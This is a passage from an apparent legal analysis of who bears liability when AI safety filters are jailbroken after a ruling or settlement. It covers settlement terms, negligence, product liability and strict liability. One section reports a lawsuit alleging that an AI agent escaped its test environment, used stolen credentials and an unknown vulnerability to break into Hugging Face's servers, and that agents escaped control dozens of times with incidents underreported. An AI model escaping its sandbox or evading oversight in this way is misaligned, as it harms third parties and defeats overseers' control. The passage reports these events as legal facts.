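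The number of attempts belongs in the paragraph because it can change what a result means. In the Suno case, GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times for one song and four times for another, then chose the outputs that showed the infringement most clearly. That is a legitimate way to prove that a copy exists, but it does not show how often an ordinary user would receive one, and a reader who sees only the chosen outputs could easily get the wrong impression.

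If nobody tested the safeguard, the judge should say so in the ruling too. *Bartz* needed only one more sentence, saying that the plaintiffs had not challenged the filter and that the court had not examined how well it resisted attack. A judge can publish the result of an attack while keeping the method confidential.

The last sentence of the sample paragraph is the hardest to write, because judges often give several reasons for a decision and prefer not to rank them. If the filter was only a supporting reason, the judge could write "I would have reached the same result without this finding." That is just as useful, because lawyers would then know that a later jailbreak does not undermine the ruling.

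### Terms for a settlement

Parties who settle have more freedom than a judge because they can agree in advance on what happens if the safeguard fails. In January 2025, a court approved a partial agreement of this kind between Anthropic and music publishers that had sued it over song lyrics. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics and to apply similar ones to new models. It could change the safeguards as long as they did not become materially less effective. If the publishers reported a failure, Anthropic had to investigate and tell them in writing how it would address the problem or that it did not intend to.

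Anthropic could keep its promise to maintain the safeguards by leaving them unchanged while attacks improved, so the promise does not cover safeguards that weaken in this way. The publishers could still use the reporting procedure, which let them complain about a failure whatever its cause. But Anthropic could reply that it would do nothing, and the publishers would then have had to go back to court.

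A fuller agreement could include the following terms. The periods are suggestions for a copyright dispute, where a few weeks' delay rarely endangers anyone.

1. **Starting point.** The agreement identifies the version of the safeguard and attaches the test results on which the parties relied.
2. **Testing.** An independent tester repeats the test every six months with current attacks, and whenever the provider changes the model.
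3. **Notice.** Either party tells the other within five working days if it learns of an attack that works.
4. **Repair.** If the failure rate exceeds a stated limit, the provider has 30 days to bring it back down.
5. **Reopening.** If the provider misses that deadline, the parties renegotiate the terms about the safeguard, and a judge or arbitrator decides if they can't agree within another 30 days. Payments for past conduct stay as they are.
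6. **Expected attacks.** The parties record that they expect new attacks, and that these do not prevent either side from using the reopening term.

The last term addresses the problem raised by *Rufo*, that a party may be unable to get an order changed because of an event it anticipated. The limit stated in the fourth term makes the duty specific enough to enforce, unlike the duty in the FTC's order against LabMD.

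Testing is only useful if the tester examines the system itself. The first assessor of Zuckerman's security programme relied only on statements, and the FTC told him in March 2023 that the assessment was insufficient. A second assessor found the improved programme adequate in February 2024. A settlement should therefore give the tester access to the running service and let the other side see the results.

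Reopening terms will lower the price of some settlements, because a company often pays mainly to end a dispute and will pay less if the dispute can return. The claimant can reduce this problem by limiting what can be reopened, as the draft does. A claimant who only wants compensation for past harm may reasonably decide not to ask for these terms.

### Citing the ruling later

A lawyer who wants to cite a ruling that relied on a safeguard should start with the opinion, because summaries tend to leave out the limits of the evidence. The US Copyright Office's summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, reports that Llama did not regurgitate any works. According to the opinion, experts obtained short passages from the plaintiffs' books, and the finding covers only the methods they tried. A reader of the summary might conclude that one leaked sentence contradicts the ruling, but the judge already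 knew that Llama could produce one.

The lawyer should then ask:

- Does the new case involve the same model, safeguard and kind of work?
- Has anybody got past the safeguard since the court's tests, and did the attack expose enough to matter legally?
- Would the judge have reached the same result without the finding?
- Has a higher court changed the ruling, or is an appeal pending?

A ruling whose factual premise has failed may still be worth citing for its legal reasoning. A lawyer defending another AI company could accurately write that Chhabria found no significant market harm where tests extracted at most 50 words, and then present tests of that company's own model. Citing *Kadrey* as proof that language models do not reproduce books would be misleading. The opposing lawyer should also check the premise, since a judge may not know about research that neither party mentions.

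### How much finality is worth

There are good reasons not to reopen old judgments. If every successful attack could reopen a case, disputes about AI safeguards would never end, because somebody will eventually break almost any safeguard. Losing parties would also have a reason to pay for attacks on the winner's product. A company that has won or settled needs to know how much money it still owes before it can plan or invest.

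The main argument against finality is that some people will lose a claim because an attack was discovered too late. An author who accepts in 2026 that a model can't reproduce a book may learn in 2028 that it always could. For past conduct, that loss is probably worth accepting if the author had a fair chance to test the model before the judgment. A court should be more willing to make an exception if the company withheld test results that showed the weakness, because the author then didn't have a fair chance.

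Finality is much harder to justify for conduct that continues. A provider that won in April has no good reason to expect the same filter to protect it from a suit over something that happens after it learned of the June attack. A new suit would leave the old judgment intact, but suing is expensive, and a songwriter with one stolen verse may never do it. A settlement that requires regular testing may be worth more to people in that position than the right to sue again, because someone else pays to find out whether the filter still works.

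## Deciding who pays for harm before the fix

A settlement binds only the people who sign it, so it doesn't cover a stranger hurt when a filter fails. In the five-date case, the researcher warned the provider on 14 June, somebody used the jailbreak on 20 June, and the fix came out on 5 July. If the attacker followed the model's instructions and physically injured another person, the attacker would be liable, but might have no money, and the police might never find them. The injured person would probably sue the provider too.

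The table shows the likely result under different liability rules. The last column covers a variation on the facts in which the provider restricts the affected feature on 16 June but the attacker gets around the restriction.

| Rule | Provider did nothing before 20 June | Provider restricted the feature on 16 June |
|---|---|---|
| US negligence law | Probably pays | Probably does not pay |
| US product law: design of the filter in March | Probably does not pay | Probably does not pay |
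| US product law: duty to warn after sale | Pays if a warning to customers would have prevented the injury | The same, if it failed to warn them |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Probably pays | May still have to pay |
| Strict liability | Pays | Pays |

### Negligence between the warning and the fix

In a US negligence case, the injured person has to prove that the provider had a duty to take reasonable care toward them, that it failed to do so, and that this failure caused the injury.

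The provider may first argue that it has no duty to protect strangers from criminals. Courts limit such duties. A car dealer, for instance, need not check whether a customer has a valid driving licence. But courts expect more from people who control very dangerous things. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 Florida ruling that anyone who holds anthrax must guard against someone stealing it and killing people with it. A provider that built a filter against dangerous requests would also struggle to claim that it did not foresee them.

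The provider could foresee the harm more specifically as time passed. From 10 June a careful provider might have found the published attack, and from 14 June this provider had the report. The injured person should concentrate on the last six days, because a claim for that period doesn't require proof that the filter was poor in March or that the provider should have been monitoring the website where the attack was published.

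The provider probably could not have finished a permanent fix by 20 June, but it could have taken an interim measure, such as pausing the feature. If the attack affected a narrow subject that few customers use, six days of restrictions would have disrupted very little work, and a jury would want to know why the provider did nothing. The provider has a stronger defense if the only effective restriction would have shut out thousands of people doing ordinary work. The advocacy group Fathom's newsletter, fathomai, lists ignoring known vulnerabilities among the usual grounds for negligence claims over data breaches, so lawyers already know how to argue such a case.

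Causation may be harder to prove, because the attacker could have used a different jailbreak, or another company's model that costs $58 to break. Ramakrishnan describes how courts help plaintiffs with this kind of uncertainty. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if conduct is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. The provider would then need to persuade the jury that the attacker would have got the same help elsewhere.

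### Guarding against hindsight

By the time of a trial, everyone knows which warning mattered. In 1995, the researchers Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave people a case about whether to take precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those deciding in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precautions. Most of those who knew that the flood had happened thought it was negligent not to take them. An attempt to correct for hindsight made no significant difference.

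A judge therefore needs to do more than tell jurors to ignore what they know. Showing them every report the provider received in June would help. Suppose there were 300 reports, and the provider's staff could reproduce 12 of the attacks, including this one. Doing nothing about one of 12 confirmed attacks is much worse than failing to pick it out of 300 unsorted messages. Expert witnesses could also work from a file that ends on 20 June, and the judge could hold a separate trial on the provider's conduct before the jury hears how badly the person was hurt.

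The fix of 5 July makes the earlier filter look inadequate, but under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, the injured person can't use a fix made after the injury to prove negligence or a defect. The rule exists because companies would otherwise have a reason to put off repairs. The injured person may still use the fix to show that one was feasible, if the provider disputes this. The rule does not cover measures taken before the injury, so either side could tell the jury about a restriction imposed on 16 June.

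fathomai worries that jurors will have to judge choices a company made ten years earlier, and that their verdict will come too late to tell anyone what reasonable care requires. That is a serious problem if the case depends on which classifier was good enough in March. It matters less for the claim about the six days, since how quickly to act on a confirmed warning will probably be a similar question in ten years' time.

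### Ramakrishnan's case for developing negligence law

Ramakrishnan argues that courts should develop negligence law for AI rather than replace it with a stricter rule, as many legal scholars want. Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the US today. It also covers situations that product liability law misses because nobody sold anything, such as when someone steals a model or a model does damage during testing.

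Negligence also lets a court consider a model's benefits. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to hack into a stranger's crypto wallet. If the developer had to pay for every such theft, it would have a strong reason to make the model a worse teacher for everyone. Similarly, a provider that pays for every jailbreak but earns little from each harmless answer will set its filters to block too much.

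The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that negligence cannot deal with dangers that no known precaution prevents, since a court can't identify anything the developer should have done. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a drug case, Pennsylvania's highest court described a range of duties from giving a warning to taking the product off the market. Ramakrishnan's reply seems right, and it means that a provider whose filter no longer works and cannot be repaired may have to withdraw the feature. But juries may be reluctant to find that a whole popular service should not exist.

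Ramakrishnan also wants courts to change negligence law in two ways. First, he proposes a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things the law would treat as crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them, such as fraud. This would fill a gap in negligence law, because people who lose money or suffer emotional distress without physical injury often can't sue for negligence.

The second change would help people who cannot see what happened inside the company. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user's suicide, the jury could infer from that alone that the developer was careless. The inference would be weaker for jailbreaks, because one successful attack is weak evidence of how careful the provider was. A court could limit the inference to attacks that were already public or had been reported to the provider. In the five-date case, the injured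 person could then reach a jury by proving that the warning arrived on 14 June and the attack still worked on 20 June, and the provider would have good reason to explain the delay.

### American product law after the sale

US courts have not resolved whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, and also allowed the negligence claim to go ahead. The parties then agreed to settle, so there was no verdict on what a careful developer would have done.

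If the filter is a product, the injured person can argue that its design was defective. In California, the defendant then has to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh the risks. The state's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, lists the feasibility of a safer design "at the time of manufacture" as a factor. That date favours the provider if nobody knew in March how to stop the attack. It is less clear when the manufacture of an online service ends. The injured person could argue that the provider supplied the filter afresh with every answer, including the one on 20 June.

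Another test for defects is whether a product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, which can weaken bystanders' claims. After a bomber turned fertiliser into a weapon in Oklahoma City, a federal appeals court rejected the victims' claim partly because the fertiliser was as safe as a farmer would expect. A provider could similarly argue that its chatbot did what its user, the attacker, wanted.

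A seller can also have duties after the sale. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, set them out in its 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which courts often follow but do not have to. Under section 10, a seller is liable for failing to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. A reasonable seller would warn when all of these conditions are met:

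- it knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk;
- it can identify people to warn, who probably do not know of the risk;
- it can get the warning to them, and they can act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

The provider met the first condition by 14 June if the report was credible. It could not have identified the eventual victim to warn them, and warning the attacker would have been pointless. But it could have told business customers, such as a school that offers the chatbot to its pupils, to switch off the feature. Section 10 therefore helps the injured person only if the attacker used the model through a customer who would have acted on the warning. If the attacker had an ordinary personal account, only the provider could have stopped the attack.

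Section 11, on recalls, is narrower. It makes a seller liable only for carelessly carrying out a recall that a government order specifically required or that the seller chose to begin. Nobody ordered the provider to withdraw its filter, so section 11 does not make it liable. The Institute wanted to avoid making manufacturers retrieve old products every time they designed a safer one. That makes sense for cars, which must be retrieved one by one, but a provider can change an online filter for everyone at once. California already allows a negligence claim if a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled or modified the product, which seems clearly the better rule for online services.

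### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. The 1985 directive still applies to earlier products, so suppose the five dates fall in 2027.

The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Nobody is entitled to expect an unbreakable filter, so the discovery of a new jailbreak may not show a defect. A provider would find it much harder to argue that people should expect its filter to fail against a jailbreak that it knows about and that has been public for ten days. The test concerns the product's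 safety rather than the provider's effort, so a provider that restricted the feature on 16 June could still lose if the restricted version was not safe enough.

Courts normally consider the safety that people could expect on the day the product went on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after that, they use the day that control ends, and being able to supply software updates counts as control. A provider that runs the filter on its own computers keeps control throughout, so courts consider the safety that people could expect on 20 June, and the good result on 1 March is little help to the provider.

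A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. The directive denies the provider this defence if the defect comes from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe and supplying them was within the provider's control. This is one of the clearest rules on safeguards that weaken without being changed. The provider is not responsible, however, if it offers an update and the product's owner fails to install it.

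A manufacturer can still argue that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Under the 1985 directive, only knowledge at the time the product went into circulation counted. The new version covers the whole period in which the product is under the manufacturer's control, so a published attack can end the defence long after release. The EU Court of Justice held in 1997 that the test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the particular manufacturer knew. An attack posted on a public website would probably count by 20 June, while one that a criminal group had kept secret would not.

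The defence might fail even for a secret attack. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected it in a case about a mineral water bottle that had exploded. The producer said it had no way to find the tiny crack in that bottle, but the court reasoned that the industry already knew reused bottles could crack and burst. Providers likewise know that filters have undiscovered holes. A court that followed this reasoning would almost never accept the defence from them, although it might treat an entirely new class of attack differently. EU countries may also abolish the defence in some circumstances, so the outcome can depend on where the injured person sues.

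The attacker's crime does not reduce what the provider owes. But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Someone who loses only money to a fraudster has to rely on national law, and the EU abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The directive also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business.

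A provider may also argue that the harm came from information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The injured person can reply that the defect lay in the filter, which is software, but no court has yet decided whether that argument succeeds.

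### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes, no matter how careful it was. US courts apply this rule to activities such as blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris into a neighbour's house even when the crew does everything right.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs in the category of ultrahazardous activities because its developers describe a risk that no safeguard fully removes. Under strict liability, judges and juries would not have to decide which precautions were reasonable, and companies would have to pay for accidents instead of leaving the cost to the public. This argument has some force because nobody can build an unbreakable filter. Safeguard decay would also be irrelevant to the claim, since the injured person would be paid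 on the same terms whether the attack was old or new.

Courts would probably hesitate to impose strict liability. An activity in common use can't be abnormally dangerous under the Institute's current summary of the law, so a dangerous ability might qualify when only one company's model has it and stop qualifying once many models do. Courts have also generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous products, such as guns, strictly liable for what buyers do with them. Porcaro acknowledges that the doctrine also traditionally covers physical harm, not stolen data or money. A legislature could remove all three obstacles.

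A more basic objection is that strict liability makes careful and careless providers pay the same compensation for an injury. In the five-date case, the provider owes the same amount whether it restricts the feature within an hour of the warning or deletes the warning. The objection is somewhat overstated, because a careful provider causes fewer injuries and so pays less often. But this incentive to be careful fails when a disaster would cost more than the company owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. The last two columns below follow from his numbers.

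| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to the public | Developer's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The developer can't lose more than $5 billion, so its expected liability with the basic programme is 1% of that, or $50 million. Adding the programme's $10 million cost brings the total to $60 million. Under strict liability, the basic programme is the cheapest for the developer, even though it is by far the worst for the public. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the disaster. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable, the developer would rather spend $50 million on it than face $60 million with the basic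 one.

Negligence also encourages the comprehensive programme, as Ramakrishnan writes, but not enough on these numbers. If a court required that programme, a developer that cared only about money would still choose the basic one, because $60 million is less than $200 million. Ramakrishnan accepts that liability cannot give companies enough reason to prevent harm on this scale, and concludes that AI needs regulation before anything goes wrong.

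### Proposals to limit liability

Some proposals would instead protect developers from the largest claims. Illinois's SB 3444, a bill introduced in 2026, would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms", such as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The developer would have to publish reports on safety and transparency, and would lose the shield if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. (The law on annual audits that Illinois enacted in July is a separate measure.)

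The shield would not affect the claim of one person injured on 20 June. But if the same jailbreak had injured 100 people, each would have to prove recklessness, which is harder than proving negligence, so each victim would have a weaker claim because more people were hurt. There is a reasonable argument for limiting liability that no insurer will cover, since a company that one accident could ruin may never release something useful. But the shield's condition about published reports works poorly for safeguards that weaken over time, because a report that was accurate in March would still satisfy it in June. A better condition would be that the developer had acted on credible warnings in time. Even without that condition, a court might find it reckless to ignore a confirmed attack for six days.

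Nuclear power offers a fairer model than a liability shield without insurance, which leaves victims to bear the whole loss. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Operators can plan for a known limit, and victims can count on quick payment up to it. Kierans and colleagues add that the cap doesn't make accidents any smaller, so somebody still has to bear the losses above it.

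### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment by exploiting a software vulnerability, according to a letter the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote on behalf of 15 states. The case does not concern safeguard decay, because no outsider had learned to beat an old filter. California also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes some protections while it trains and tests its models.

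The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks beforehand, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

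OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company also pointed to its stronger safeguards, a new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions, and the technical and independent reports it has published, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Xinhua lists more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access among the changes.

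The first part of this answer may hurt OpenAI as much as it helps. If every lab has the problem, OpenAI may be no worse than its competitors, but the danger is harder to call unforeseeable. An industry's common practice can also be careless, as in the case of the tugs without radios.

The ruling could still matter for jailbreaks because it may address how precisely a company has to foresee an attack. Boone reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. California argues that OpenAI should have expected models with such abilities to break out of a weak environment. It does not allege that the company should have known about that vulnerability. If the court accepts this argument, people injured after a jailbreak could argue that a provider only has to foresee the general kind of attack. A provider could answer that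 OpenAI chose the conditions of its own test, whereas attackers choose how to attack a public filter.

The case will not decide who compensates an injured person. California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It seeks court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000, but it could count differently, such as by the number of people misled. The court orders are likely to matter more than the penalties. The allegations in the complaint have not yet been proven.

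### Records that each side should keep

Under most of these rules, who pays depends on what the provider knew between 14 and 20 June and how it responded. Both sides can keep evidence of that.

| Subject | What the provider should keep | What the injured person should keep or request |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Dated results, including failures, and a working copy of the filter and model as they were on 20 June | An independent test of that same version |
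| Warnings | When each report arrived, who read it, and whether the attack worked | A dated copy of the published attack, and the researcher's message with any reply |
| Fixes considered | Each possible restriction, with its expected effect on harmless requests | Evidence that competitors were already using such a measure |
| Reasons for delay | Who decided to wait and why, written down that day | The provider's public statements from the same period |
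| The attack | Usage records from 20 June | Medical records, and anything the police found on the attacker's devices |

The parties are likely to argue most about warnings. Florida's suit against OpenAI alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). British Columbia is suing OpenAI over a school shooting and alleges that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). A provider should also keep warnings that turned out to be wrong, because they show the jury how hard it was to recognise the right one.

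The reasons for delay are the easiest record to neglect. Suppose an engineer writes on 15 June that pausing the feature would cut off 4,000 hospital users, and that a narrower restriction will be ready on the 18th. A jury may disagree with the decision to wait, but it can see that somebody weighed the danger. If the provider first explains this at a trial three years later, it will sound like an excuse. Fear of liability discourages companies from writing these reasons down, but Kierans and colleagues cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry which found that thorough safety records can significantly reduce a company's exposure.

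The injured person has to act quickly. If the provider deletes usage data after 30 days, as Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 suggests it might, the records of 20 June will be gone by 20 July. Before then, the injured person should write to the provider and ask it to preserve the records and the exact version of the system. The states led by Iowa sent OpenAI such a request two weeks after the company announced the Hugging Face incident. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) also asked the company not to punish employees who report unlawful or harmful activities, since an employee may know about a warning that nobody recorded.

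In the US, a company must keep relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it deliberately destroys records, a court can let the jury assume they would have hurt the company's case. Under the EU directive, a court can order the provider to disclose evidence once the injured person shows that the claim is plausible, and will presume a defect if the provider refuses. Claims under the directive can generally begin up to ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A provider that may need to prove what it did in those six days should keep the file for at least as long as a claim can begin.
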